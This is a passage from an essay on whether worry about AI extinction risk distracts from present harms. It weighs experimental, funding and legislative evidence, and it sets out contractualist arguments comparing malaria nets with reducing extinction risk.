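The headlines made people more worried about existential harm. Most ratings for immediate harm also went up slightly, and in the first study the rise was clear. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harm, those ratings should have gone down. Perhaps people who read that AI may destroy humanity become warier of AI in general. In the third study, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it, but they rated the impact of the two about the same.

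The awkward result is in the second study. After reading about the end of humanity, participants thought that harms such as biased decisions would matter less if they happened, a fall of 0.42 on a ten-point scale. This is much what a critic would predict, because such harms look trivial beside extinction. The fall just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it is larger than the 0.31 rise that the same kind of headline produced in belief that AI is capable of causing existential harm.

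Hoes and Gilardi ran the third study partly to check such results, and they did not find the fall again. A range calculated from the reported figures runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so the study is evidence against a drop as big as 0.42 but doesn't rule out a small one. The results of the second and third studies differ by more than chance would usually produce, perhaps partly because participants in the second rated a single statement of each kind, whereas those in the third rated all of them. A simple average of the two results gives a fall of about 0.16 points.

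The article's title is therefore a little too confident. Hoes and Gilardi's own summary, that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, is better. Hoes was also careful to say, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

The experiments also leave out one of the main ways distraction could happen. The control group read no headlines, so the existential headlines added to what people would otherwise have seen. In a newspaper, a story about extinction may take the place of one about a man the police wrongly arrested, and readers who never hear about him can't worry about him. The experiments couldn't detect that loss. Because participants read five headlines in one sitting, the experiments also can't show how people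 would respond to such headlines every week for three years. People might grow more suspicious of AI in general, or get bored with the subject.

As in the psychologists' studies of moral circles, participants could rate everything as highly as they liked. Hoes and Gilardi collected rankings in their first two studies, along with attitudes to other social issues, but the published article concentrates on capability, likelihood and impact. We can therefore learn a good deal from it about concern for people harmed by AI, such as the man with the wrongly matched face, but almost nothing about concern for the child with malaria.

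Even so, this is the strongest evidence on any part of the distraction hypothesis, because Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned what each participant read. Researchers can't run a similar experiment on foundations or parliaments. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, had made the distraction argument himself but changed his mind more than a year before the study appeared. He praised the study and said publicly that he had been wrong.

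### Signs of attention in 2023

Attention is harder to measure outside an experiment. In late 2023, someone who works in AI governance looked for signs of it and posted the results on the Effective Altruism Forum. The writer admitted to being closer to the people worried about existential risk than to their critics, and complained that both sides had made claims about distraction without looking at data.

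Public interest in extinction from AI had jumped that spring, and Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose too. Those searches should have fallen if interest in extinction had crowded out concern about present harms. The writer then used a simple statistical model that tried to allow for overall interest in AI. When searches for existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, rose by about 0.3 and searches for Bender by about 0.4. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3, but people look up copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI. Most of the other estimates were too close to zero to mean much.

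Bender, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, another prominent critic of the AI industry, also gained Twitter followers faster during or after the wave of publicity. This is only weak evidence that present suffering got more attention. Journalists who write about extinction often interview someone who thinks the idea is nonsense, and that person becomes better known. But if the interview is about whether the world will end, the public may learn Bender's name without learning much about wage theft.

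Grants are a better indicator because they pay for work. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, up from $570,000 over five years in 2021. Ford also gave the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Hanna works, $1.1 million over two years, after giving it $1 million over three years in 2021. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms from AI.

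The release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022 makes this evidence difficult to interpret, because interest in almost everything to do with AI rose afterwards. The Algorithmic Justice League might have received even more money if nobody had mentioned extinction, or it might have received less. Foundations also take months to decide on a grant, so a change of mood in the spring would not necessarily affect their decisions by August. Still, the figures make it hard to believe that talk of extinction had an immediate and drastic effect on organisations that work on present harms.

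The writer came to think that people should stop arguing about distraction and argue about how large the risks are. Few would object to extinction getting a lot of attention if everyone agreed that there was a 10% chance of it within twenty years, and nobody would defend giving it any if everyone agreed that the chance was negligible. But even if people agreed about the risk, a charity for wrongly arrested men would still have to find a way to pay its staff if its donors moved on, and it would still want to know whether they were likely to.

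### Where one large funder's money goes

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the best place to look for displaced money because it pays for both kinds of work. Its largest funding partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. In 2024 it committed $168 million to its work on AI safety and $30 million to biosecurity. Both figures have grown enormously since then:

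| Purpose | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and building up the field | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $65 million | Over $150 million by September |
| Health and wellbeing of people, and farm animals | Over $400 million | At least $1 billion, counting only GiveWell's recommendations |

The 2025 figure in the bottom row comes from Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026). It includes money for chickens and pigs as well as people, so catastrophic risks probably received more that year than human health did.

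In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised that year's allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) describes this as nearly doubling everything Coefficient Giving had previously committed to those recommendations over a decade. In the same year that it expected to spend over $1 billion on AI safety, it also made by far its largest commitment to some of the most cost-effective ways of saving children's lives.

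GiveWell reports that it raised $616 million in the year to January 2026, 49% more than the year before. According to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), it committed $418 million in grants in 2025 and had already committed more than $400 million in 2026 by the middle of the year. It thought the 2026 total might reach $1 billion or more. Its research staff grew from 38 to 79 in two years, which let it examine more programmes.

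These numbers are hard to explain if fear of extinction drains money from malaria charities, but rising totals don't prove that nothing has been lost. Suppose a foundation used to give $400 million a year to global health. Its founders become richer and would now give $900 million to health, but because they have started to worry about AI, they give $600 million to health and $300 million to AI safety. Health charities receive $200 million more than before, but $300 million less than they would have otherwise. Published accounts show only the increase, because they don't record what the founders would have given if they had never worried about AI.

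Whether AI safety funding takes money from people suffering now depends on how that money would otherwise have been used. If all of the $1 billion for AI safety in 2026 would have gone to GiveWell's charities instead, it would have saved 200,000 people at $5,000 a life. If only a tenth would have gone to them, the figure is 20,000. If the money would have stayed invested or gone to a university's new business school, the AI grants took nothing from malaria patients. A critic and a defender can therefore agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether the grants prevented 200,000 people from being saved.

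Even the first of those estimates is probably somewhat too high, because charities have a limited number of cheap ways to save lives. In 2026 GiveWell lowered the standard a programme must meet from eight times its benchmark to six, so a programme that only just qualifies now does about three quarters as much good per dollar as one that only just qualified before. Another billion dollars would probably lower the standard again.

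Some evidence suggests that part of the money is displaced. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), its chief executive Alexander Berger wrote that it still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds". He said it usually tries to make the last dollar in each fund do about the same amount of good. Under that method, if its staff come to think that AI grants do more good than they used to believe, they should move money towards AI. Berger had worked for years on global health and was at first sceptical that work on AI risks was as important as his colleagues thought, but by March 2026 he had come to see fast progress in AI as the default. He also wrote that nearly every fund had a larger budget in 2026, so for the moment most of the choices were about which should grow fastest.

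Smaller charities may have been affected more. In an update on a programme that encourages effective giving and careers, Open Philanthropy (2025) reported that the wider effective altruist movement was increasingly focusing on global catastrophic risks, and that this was "creating some challenges" for global health and wellbeing initiatives. The programme's budget was modest, at around $10 million a year, but this account deserves more weight than a critic's suspicion because the funder has a stake in both causes.

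Some people have the opposite worry, that money for present suffering comes at the expense of other causes. In *Eric Dalva’s Quick takes*, a forum thread about the $1 billion for GiveWell, one participant called the decision bad. Another had assumed that the money was taken from other causes and was much less opposed after hearing that it might not be. Someone else pointed out that Coefficient Giving no longer publishes a yearly overview of all its grants, which makes it harder for outsiders to check whether other causes lost money.

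The surge in health spending may not last, and Coefficient Giving calls it a one-off. In *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), it says it expects a lot of new money for global health in the next few years and wants charities to grow in time to use it well, so funders who have cash now should spend it sooner. It admits that the new money depends on some very volatile assets, how much of their value the owners give away soon, and how much of that goes to health. It thinks the amount is as likely to be far larger than it expects as to be low or zero.

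Berger expects much of the new philanthropy to come from the AI boom. If he is right, the industry that Hanna and Bender accuse of distracting the public could end up paying for many mosquito nets. Coefficient Giving already invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies for charitable reasons, and its standard practice is now to donate any resulting shares to the Against Malaria Foundation.

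These sums are all small compared with what governments spend. Coefficient Giving launched a $165 million fund in September 2026 to help poorer countries cope with aid cuts, and said that global aid was falling faster than at any point on record. About $50 million of GiveWell's grants in the first half of the year went directly to needs the cuts had created, such as HIV treatment and malaria prevention. It would be very hard to blame the cuts on fear of extinction. Someone who wants more money for sick children would probably do better to lobby a finance ministry than to argue with people who worry about existential risk.

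Her own case is much clearer than Coefficient Giving's. Every pound she gives to the new cause came from the old one, so her friend can see the displacement without a study. But he can't infer from her case that the new cause gets most of its money this way. A colleague who had never given to charity might make a first donation out of fear, and malaria patients would lose nothing.

### When people change their work

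80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, is a clear example of an organisation shifting its effort. In 2025 it announced that it would put its proactive effort into helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. It defined AGI, roughly, as AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. It thought AGI by 2030 was plausible and that too few people were preparing for it.

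The change was less sudden than it may have looked. 80,000 Hours had ranked risks from AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, though the effort it put into them had varied. It also kept its older articles and podcasts available, so a student can still read about careers in global health. But it openly chose to narrow its focus, and because its staff is limited, the hours its advisers spend on AI safety aren't available for other problems. This case is evidence against the claim that the two concerns never compete.

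How much people suffering now lose when 80,000 Hours persuades a reader to work on existential risk depends on what that reader would otherwise have done. If a software engineer who would have spent his career improving online advertisements moves to AI safety, no malaria patient is worse off. If a doctor who was about to join a vaccination programme in Nigeria does the same, patients could lose out, depending on who takes her place. The programme loses little if a second applicant was nearly as good, but if she was the only one who could run it, children may go without vaccines.

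Nobody seems to have worked out how many of 80,000 Hours' readers resemble the engineer and how many the doctor. Researchers could ask people, before they receive any advice, what they expect to do for the next five years, and later compare the answers with what they did. A control group that got its advice a year later would show how many would have changed their plans anyway. Without such a study, we know from the move that effort can be displaced, but not how much help anyone lost.

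### What lawmakers did about both

Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, complained in October 2023 that talk of hypothetical harms shifts "resources and legislative attention". At the end of that month President Biden issued an executive order on AI, the first major American policy since extinction had become a popular subject. The order dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, which one would not expect if the danger of extinction had pushed other harms aside. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". In the same months, members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on workers' rights, deepfakes and interference in elections.

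An executive order has no length limit, so it can address one more danger without dropping another, but an event with a fixed timetable has to divide its time between subjects. At the summit on AI safety that the British government held in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. The fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality together. The organisers said beforehand that they did not mean to belittle these problems, and that they thought existing international processes and national governments would handle them better. That is a reasonable way to divide the work, provided that someone does address these problems elsewhere.

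Officials also have to enforce a law once it passes, and an agency that hires ten people to test dangerous models may have no money left to hire ten more to investigate biased hiring. And gains made together don't always last. When President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, he revoked the parts on civil rights along with the parts on dangerous models.

Narayanan thinks the fear of distraction has not come true in politics either. He points to several cases since the 2023 order in which campaigners for AI safety and campaigners for AI ethics benefited from each other's work, though they are generally unwilling to cooperate. This is plausible if both groups want things like independent testing and more openness from companies, but less so for rules that serve only one of them. For example, testing whether a model can help design a virus doesn't help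 a warehouse worker whose employer lets software set his pay.

California's lawmakers have acted on both present and catastrophic harms from AI. In September 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that makes the largest AI developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks. About two weeks later he vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying on software alone to discipline or dismiss workers. Newsom said the bill was too broad, and in the same fortnight he signed a law on companion chatbots in response to harm that had already happened to children. That law and his stated reason for the veto weaken the argument that the first two decisions support the distraction hypothesis.

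California's AI acts of September 2026 cover both auditing and firing decisions made by AI alone, so the state continued to address present harms after it had dealt with catastrophic ones. One state is not much evidence, and nobody can say whether a rule on firing would have come sooner if lawmakers had never heard of existential risk. A worker fired by software in the meantime has a real grievance, but it is hard to trace to the people who worried about extinction.

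## Weighing the claims of people suffering now

Whatever other funders do, a donor still has to decide where to give her own money. Suppose she has $40 million. She can spend it on malaria nets and save 8,000 lives, at $5,000 each, or on a project that lowers the risk of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, the project also saves 8,000 lives in expectation, the break-even point calculated earlier. Nets are a fair comparison because even Greaves and MacAskill treat them as roughly the best use of money for near-term benefit.

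If only expected lives mattered, the donor could choose by tossing a coin. Many people would be shocked if she did. They think the children who need nets have a stronger claim on her, and some would still think so if the project were two or ten times as effective. To judge whether they are right, it helps to assume she knows the one-in-a-million figure is correct, although in practice nobody could.

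### Comparing one person's claim with another's

Someone who puts existential risk first might have to explain that choice to a mother in Malawi whose son sleeps without a bed net. Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, by Bob Fischer and an anonymous collaborator, starts from a conversation of this kind. (AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation.) The paper applies the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if the agent can't justify it to each person it affects. Under this theory, each person objects separately, so five people can't combine their weak objections into a strong one.

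In Scanlon's best-known example, a technician called Jones is getting painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room during the World Cup final. You can free him only by interrupting the broadcast for ten minutes. No viewer's loss would come close to Jones's suffering, so you must free him however many millions are watching.

The same method seems to favour nets. Nets cost about $6 each, so $40 million buys nearly seven million, and if two people sleep under each net, they protect about 13 million people. If the nets save 8,000 of those people, each person has on average a one in 1,700 chance of being saved. For a child under five, the chance may be nearer one in 250, since malaria mostly kills small children. The extinction project gives everyone on earth a one in a million chance. The average net user's claim is therefore about 600 times as strong as anyone's claim to the project,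 and it makes no difference that the project would help far more people.

But one in 1,700 is also a small chance. The donor can be almost sure that thousands of these people will die without nets, but she can't name one of them. Philosophers call them statistical victims, and contractualists disagree about how strong their claims are. Johann Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, explored the problem with a story about a million children who will die of a virus unless they get one of three vaccines:

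| Vaccine | What happens to the million children |
|---|---|
| 1 | All survive, but each has one leg permanently paralysed |
| 2 | Each has a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of dying |
| 3 | 999,000 stay healthy, and 1,000 whom doctors can already name die |

Frick judges claims ex ante, meaning by each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, illustrates this with a girl called Ann. If full health is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, Vaccine 1 gives her 8 and Vaccine 2 gives her 9.99 on average, as they do every other child. If the doctors choose Vaccine 2, they can tell even the parents of a child who dies that they chose what was best for that child on the evidence they had. If they choose Vaccine 3, they can't say this to the 1,000 children who are certain to die.

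Other contractualists judge claims ex post, by what actually happens to people. Vaccine 2 will almost certainly leave some children dead, and each of them would lose far more than the use of a leg. A strict ex post contractualist would therefore choose Vaccine 1 and leave a million children with a paralysed leg, even though each child had better prospects with Vaccine 2.

A strict ex ante view can count against buying the nets. Suppose the same $40 million could instead cure one girl, Mary, who will certainly die without treatment. Her claim is 1,700 times as strong as the average net user's, so on this view the donor must cure Mary and let 8,000 others die. A reader raised a similar case under the Rethink Priorities post, and Fischer replied that the problem was "bad but not a dealbreaker". He thinks every moral theory has some horrible implications, and that a person's claim to help is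 weaker when the help is very expensive. But if the cost weakens Mary's claim enough that the donor should buy the nets instead, the donor is already considering how many other people the money could save.

Rüger's objection shows that an ex ante claim can depend on ignorance. A villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes, one made of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. You must let him shoot either at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose glass will stop the bullets but shatter and disfigure the hostages, lowering each one's wellbeing from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that one hostage, Zeta, is in the ordinary box, you should spare her. But if the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected wellbeing is 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. On Frick's view, you should then let him kill whoever is in the ordinary box.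 Rüger cannot see why making the boxes opaque should change the answer.

Nobody knows which of the net users would die without a net. If a doctor gave the donor a list of the 8,000 who would, their claims would become 1,700 times as strong under ex ante contractualism, though they would be in no more danger than before. *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, by John (2014), seems about right in concluding that ex ante contractualism may not be able to provide a complete ethics of risk, but does identify considerations that any such ethics should include.

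Some contractualists defend putting known people first. *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* argues that only actual people can give us the reasons that contractualism requires, so someone we know to exist takes priority over someone who may not. Health officials face a similar choice when HIV drugs are scarce, because they can use them either to treat patients or to protect people who are not yet infected. Macklin and Cowan (2012), in *Given Resource Constraints, It Would Be Unethical To Divert Antiretroviral Drugs*, sided with the patients. Frick's *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS* considers the harder case in which prevention could save more lives. Nets are also a form of prevention, so anyone who thinks that the sick always come first should give the $40 million to hospitals rather than spend it on nets.

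The case for the nets is stronger if the donor judges claims ex post. She expects the nets to prevent about 8,000 deaths, and each person who would otherwise die has almost as strong a claim as Mary, whether or not the donor can name them. Scanlon favors saving the greater number when claims are equal, because if you saved one person rather than two, the second of the two could complain that you had acted as if she weren't there. So the donor should buy nets rather than cure Mary. Whether she should also buy nets rather than reduce the risk of extinction depends on how she counts the claims of eight billion people who will probably come to no harm.

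### Adding up small claims

*Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran 2025) describes a bystander who sees an unconscious man on a railway track. She can stop the train, which will make all its passengers slightly late, or let it kill him. She ought to stop it, however many passengers are on board. Curran gives two reasons for not adding up the delays. Nobody experiences the total, so no one suffers a loss comparable to the man's. It also seems disrespectful to tell a man that his life must be weighed against other people's minor delays.

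Neither reason obviously applies to extinction, because its victims would lose their lives. Most philosophers who distrust adding up harms across people still allow it for serious harms. They would save ten people from paralysis in all four limbs rather than one person from death, and would say the ten have claims strong enough to be "relevant" to hers. By that standard, eight billion deaths are certainly relevant when weighed against 8,000 deaths.

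Curran answers that each person's claim to the extinction project is small because the project reduces their risk by so little. She imagines that Harry sees a child choking across a dangerous road. If he crosses, there is a tiny chance that a car will kill him, but nearly everyone would say he must cross anyway. Curran concludes that a tiny risk of death should count no more against a large one than a headache would. In one of Fischer's examples, Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people have a 1% chance each. Fischer thinks you should probably save Amy, even though saving her prevents half a death on average and removing the risk from the others would prevent two.

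These examples are persuasive, but the strictest version of the principle has absurd results. A mayor can spend a small grant on a road repair that saves each of 300 commuters an hour, or on a laboratory air filter that removes a one-in-a-million chance of a leak that would kill everyone. At Jones's figure of $10 million a life, that reduction in risk is worth $10 to each person, and many commuters would pay more than $10 to save an hour. If the mayor compares claims strictly one at a time, she repairs the road, giving up 8,000 expected lives to save 300 hours.

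She can escape this result by letting claims of similar strength add up, since $10 is not trivial beside an hour of someone's time. But then the right choice depends on whether donors pool their money, which shouldn't matter. Suppose a hundred donors each have $40 million, and every dollar buys as much as the last. Together they can either reduce the risk of extinction by one in 10,000 or buy nets for 1.3 billion people, each of whom still gains one chance in 1,700. The average net user's claim is now only six times as strong as anyone's claim to the project, instead of 600 times, which might be close enough for the claims to add up. So each donor should buy nets when acting alone, but the hundred acting together might do just as well to fund the project.

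Rethink Priorities accepts that a large enough reduction in risk would take priority over work on global poverty even on contractualist grounds, if the danger threatens people now alive. Fischer doubts that many people should believe the reduction would be that large, but this is a disagreement about facts, which contractualism can't settle.

### Being almost certain to help nobody

The donor will almost certainly save thousands of lives if she buys nets, but if she funds the project, she has only a one-in-a-million chance of saving anyone. Curran presses this point with the example of Arthur, a philanthropist who can pay either for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or for AI security research. The hundred million people now living in a country face a one-in-a-million risk of dying in an AI catastrophe, and funding the research would halve that risk. The research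 saves 50 lives in expectation, but in any actual outcome either everybody in the country dies or nobody does.

Curran thinks that if each of the hundred million faced a separate risk, as they do with car accidents, Arthur could tell the patients that he expected to save about 50 other people. With a shared risk, he would have to admit that he expected to save no one. She argues that he should therefore reduce each of the hundred million claims to almost nothing before comparing it with a patient's, even when judging ex post.

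Curran considers the suggestion that the donor should instead add up the possible deaths first and then allow for how unlikely they are. He would then count eight billion deaths, multiply by one in a million, and get 8,000 again. She replies with the example of a new flight path that saves many passengers time but carries a tiny risk of a plane falling on an island's only inhabitant. If we compared his death with their convenience before allowing for the odds, we could never permit the route. The example shows that we sometimes have to treat a small risk of death as a small matter, but not that we may do so when the same accident would kill everyone, as the mayor's choice suggests.

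A woman in Dhaka whose chance of dying falls by one in a million gains the same amount whether the danger would have killed her alone or along with everybody else. Being certain that they have saved somebody may make donors feel better, but that is a benefit to the donors. Strictly preferring sure rescues would also rule out much ordinary prudence. A government that did so would seldom pay to prevent rare disasters, including tsunamis that mostly drown poor people.

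Curran writes that a plausible moral theory should at least permit us to attend to catastrophic risks and natural disasters, but she suspects that no theory can consistently permit this and also support saving the man on the track. A donor can reasonably give some extra weight to a sure rescue without adopting a rule that always puts it first. The donor also has a practical reason to prefer a sure rescue, because she can check afterwards whether the nets arrived.

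### Giving priority to the worst off

Many philosophers think a benefit matters more if it goes to someone whose life is worse. On this view, a year of good health matters more if it goes to a refugee than to a dentist in Geneva, even if both would enjoy it equally. This gives people who use malaria nets a strong claim, because most of those who would otherwise die are small children in poor countries, and a child who dies at two has had less out of life than almost anyone else.

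But extinction would kill poor children too. Suppose that one person in ten worldwide is as badly off as the net users. Of the 8,000 expected lives that the project saves, 800 belong to these people and 7,200 to people who are better off. The donor can then give extra weight to the worst off and see what happens:

| How she counts a life among the worst off | Nets | Extinction project |
|---|---|---|
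| The same as any other | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Twice as much | 16,000 | 8,800 |
| Five times as much | 40,000 | 11,200 |
| She counts only the worst off | 8,000 | 800 |

Giving even modest extra weight to the poor puts the nets well ahead. But their advantage can't exceed ten to one, however much she favours the poor, because a tenth of the people the project protects are as badly off as the net users. If $40 million reduced the risk by more than one in 100,000, the project would save more of the poorest people in expectation than the nets would.

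Curran mentions that if a catastrophe is likely, the future people it threatens have worse prospects than they seem to, which may strengthen their claims. The same should apply to people alive now. But the child in Malawi faces malaria as well as the same catastrophe as the dentist, so he is still worse off.

Some people would go further and help the worst off first, however much others lose as a result. That rule needn't favour nets, because some people suffer more than most malaria patients do. Readers of the Rethink Priorities post suggested working against slavery, or getting people released from places where guards torture them. A donor who followed the rule strictly might spend the whole $40 million on a handful of prisoners.

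### Harms the donor causes or profits from

A man who pushes someone into a river has a stronger duty to pull her out than a passer-by has. If rich people have caused the suffering of the poor, or profit from it, they may have a similar duty to help them, and can't fulfil that duty by doing more good for somebody else. The philosopher Thomas Pogge has argued that rich countries harm the world's poor by upholding unjust international rules on trade and borrowing.

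Rethink Priorities doubts that claims to repair for past wrongs always come first. In its example, Bill has maliciously thrown a rock through Ann's window. He can either repair the window or save Carl, a stranger, from a slow and agonising death, and he clearly ought to save Carl. Fischer and his collaborator apply this reasoning to reparations for American slavery. They accept that descendants of slaves may have strong claims, but they aren't sure that any of these is stronger than the claim of a child who will die of malaria without help.

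Their example is too easy, though, because a window matters so little. If the rock had hit Ann's head, and Bill could pay either for an operation to save her or for treatment to save Carl and another stranger, many people would say he owed the money to Ann. When the harms are equally serious, the person who caused one of them can't decide whom to help just by counting how many people he could save.

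A duty of this kind does not automatically favour bed nets, because most donors did not cause anyone's malaria. A factory owner who has poisoned a river owes clean water to the villagers downstream before he owes anyone a net, even if GiveWell recommends nets.

People also cause most of the danger of extinction. Rethink Priorities notes that Ord puts the risk from an asteroid at one in a million, a tiny fraction of his figure for engineered pandemics. A farmer in Malawi did not ask anyone to build nuclear warheads or powerful AI, and she will probably see little of the profit. The governments and companies that endanger her owe her protection, just as a careless driver owes it to pedestrians. If the donor made her $40 million from shares in an AI company, she may owe the world safety research before nets. If she made it from a coal mine, she may first owe help to the miners with damaged lungs.

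### Whether empathy should decide

Critics such as Crary, who accuses longtermists of callousness, might expect a donor with more empathy to choose the nets. But the psychologist Paul Bloom argued in *Against Empathy* (2016) that people often make worse moral decisions when they rely on empathy, by which he meant feeling what another person feels. He compared empathy to a spotlight that picks out one person and leaves everyone else in the dark.

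Bloom describes an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues about Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who is waiting for treatment to ease her pain. Participants could move her up the waiting list, ahead of other children who were also suffering and needed the treatment more, but whom nobody had described. Those the researchers had asked to imagine her feelings were much more likely to move her up than those they had asked to stay objective.

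The donor could make the same mistake. A photograph of one feverish boy might move her more than any description of the project. Empathy is weaker for future suffering, so it would probably lead her to choose the nets even if the project saved ten times as many people. It would also lead her to choose Mary over the nets. Bloom prefers what he calls compassion, a concern for other people's good that doesn't require sharing their pain. Someone can feel it and still count how many people each choice would help.

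Care ethicists, who start from relationships rather than general rules, would object that Bloom leaves out what we learn by paying attention. Some of them draw on the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch's example of a woman who thinks her son's wife is vulgar and noisy. She makes herself look again, fairly and patiently, and comes to see her daughter-in-law as spontaneous and cheerful, even though the younger woman's behaviour hasn't changed. The older woman has discovered something about her that she couldn't have worked out from a principle.

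Attention to particular people can be just as informative in a malaria programme. A health worker who sits with families in the evening may learn that they fold the nets away because it is too hot to sleep under them, which a donor would not learn from calculating dollars per death. Someone who has nursed a dying child also knows better than most economists what one of the 8,000 deaths would be like. This knowledge should make the donor humbler about her calculations and more careful about how she helps.

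It doesn't settle which group she should help, however. The people she has never met are as real as the family the health worker visits, and she can't sit with 8,000 of them, let alone eight billion. In *Caring* (1984), Nel Noddings, one of the founders of care ethics, wrote that she was not obliged to care for starving children in Africa, because she couldn't do so properly without abandoning the people close to her. She later made more room for concern about strangers. But if closeness determines whom to help, the nurse in Leeds should stop sending money to Malawi, and her friend's complaint about malaria fails too.

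### Compassion for people who will never exist

Some longtermists answer the charge of coldness by saying that caring about people you will never meet is the most generous form of compassion. This is convincing if those people will exist. Burying nuclear waste safely spares someone an illness, even if she is born in five thousand years. The reply is less convincing about extinction, because if humanity dies out in 2040, nobody will be born in 2140 to suffer from it or miss anything.

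Bramble (2023) makes this his main objection in *The Heart of the Problem with Longtermism*. Like people who hold a person-affecting view, he thinks creating a happy person does her no favour. Many longtermists agree but say the extra happiness makes the world better even though it benefits nobody.

Bramble tests the view that extra happy lives are valuable in themselves by imagining a wand that could create trillions of happy beings in a part of the universe that no one will ever visit. On this view, someone who puts the wand down unused and goes back to normal life has done something extraordinarily bad. To Bramble, it doesn't seem bad at all. He also imagines a distant utopia whose people have achieved everything they wanted and unanimously decide to have no children. He finds nothing to regret in their extinction, though it too prevents trillions of happy lives.

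The wand is the better test. The people in the utopia have finished what they set out to do and agree to stop, while a real catastrophe would cut short projects and families that people care about now. Someone could think real extinction would be far worse for this reason, without believing that anyone had wronged the unborn.

Curran makes a different objection in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, which argues that contractualism is largely incompatible with longtermism. She is willing to assume that future people have the same kind of claim on us as the living, but argues that each claim is extremely weak because we can seldom change their prospects by more than a tiny amount. Fischer and his collaborator add that any particular future person is extremely unlikely to be born, because her parents produce so many sperm and eggs. This argument goes too far. In MacAskill's example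 of broken glass on a forest path, it hardly matters that nobody knows which child will cut herself, or that her parents might have had a different child.

Bramble's objection seriously weakens the case for preventing extinction for the sake of people who would otherwise never be born. It doesn't affect other longtermist aims, such as preventing a cruel regime from ruling people who will exist anyway. It also doesn't weaken the case for the donor's project, because the 8,000 people it is expected to save are all already alive. Bramble himself says that extinction would greatly harm the last generation. You can feel compassion for a garment worker in Dhaka who might die in a pandemic in 2035, whether or not you think it matters that her great-grandchildren are born.

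The garment worker may be poor, but malaria is not a danger where she lives, so the nets do nothing for her. The project gives her one chance in a million. The donor can tell her that a small boy in Malawi stood to gain far more from the money, that he would have died after two years of life, and that buying nets was nearly certain to save thousands like him. These are good reasons, and they should be enough to decide in favour of the nets as long as the expected lives saved are equal. But the donor can't tell her that living people come before imaginary ones, or the poor before the rich, because everyone the project would help is alive too, and some of them are poor.

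They would not be enough at any odds. If $40 million could cut the risk by one in 10,000, the project would save 800,000 lives in expectation, including those of about 80,000 people as badly off as the boy. The donor could still buy the nets, but it would be much harder for her to say she did so for the sake of the poor.

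## Judging the political accusation

The donor in that example decided alone how to spend her $40 million, and nobody in Malawi or Dhaka had a say. People who make the political accusation object to this as much as to what she might buy. They say that existential risk is a worry of rich technologists, that it leaves out race, class and empire, and that it suits the companies that talk about it. They are nearly always writing about AI, and the people who warn of an AI catastrophe often sell the product that might cause it.

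### How the critics put it

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter. More than 2,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible. The letter, reprinted in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly.

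The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper that compared language models to parrots stringing words together without understanding them. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, objected three days later in a statement on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023). They wrote that the letter's hypothetical risks were the focus of "a dangerous ideology called longtermism", which ignored actual harms. They said the letter did not address companies exploiting workers and taking other people's data, the spread of synthetic images and text, or a few people gaining ever more power.

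That was slightly unfair, since the letter had asked for watermarks to help people tell real from synthetic media. The statement welcomed that proposal. But the letter didn't mention the workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering a chatbot's output, or the migrants who face "digital border walls". The statement said people like these should have a say in what happens. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell called ignoring present harms "a privilege that some of us don't have". The Musk Foundation had given the Future of Life Institute about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

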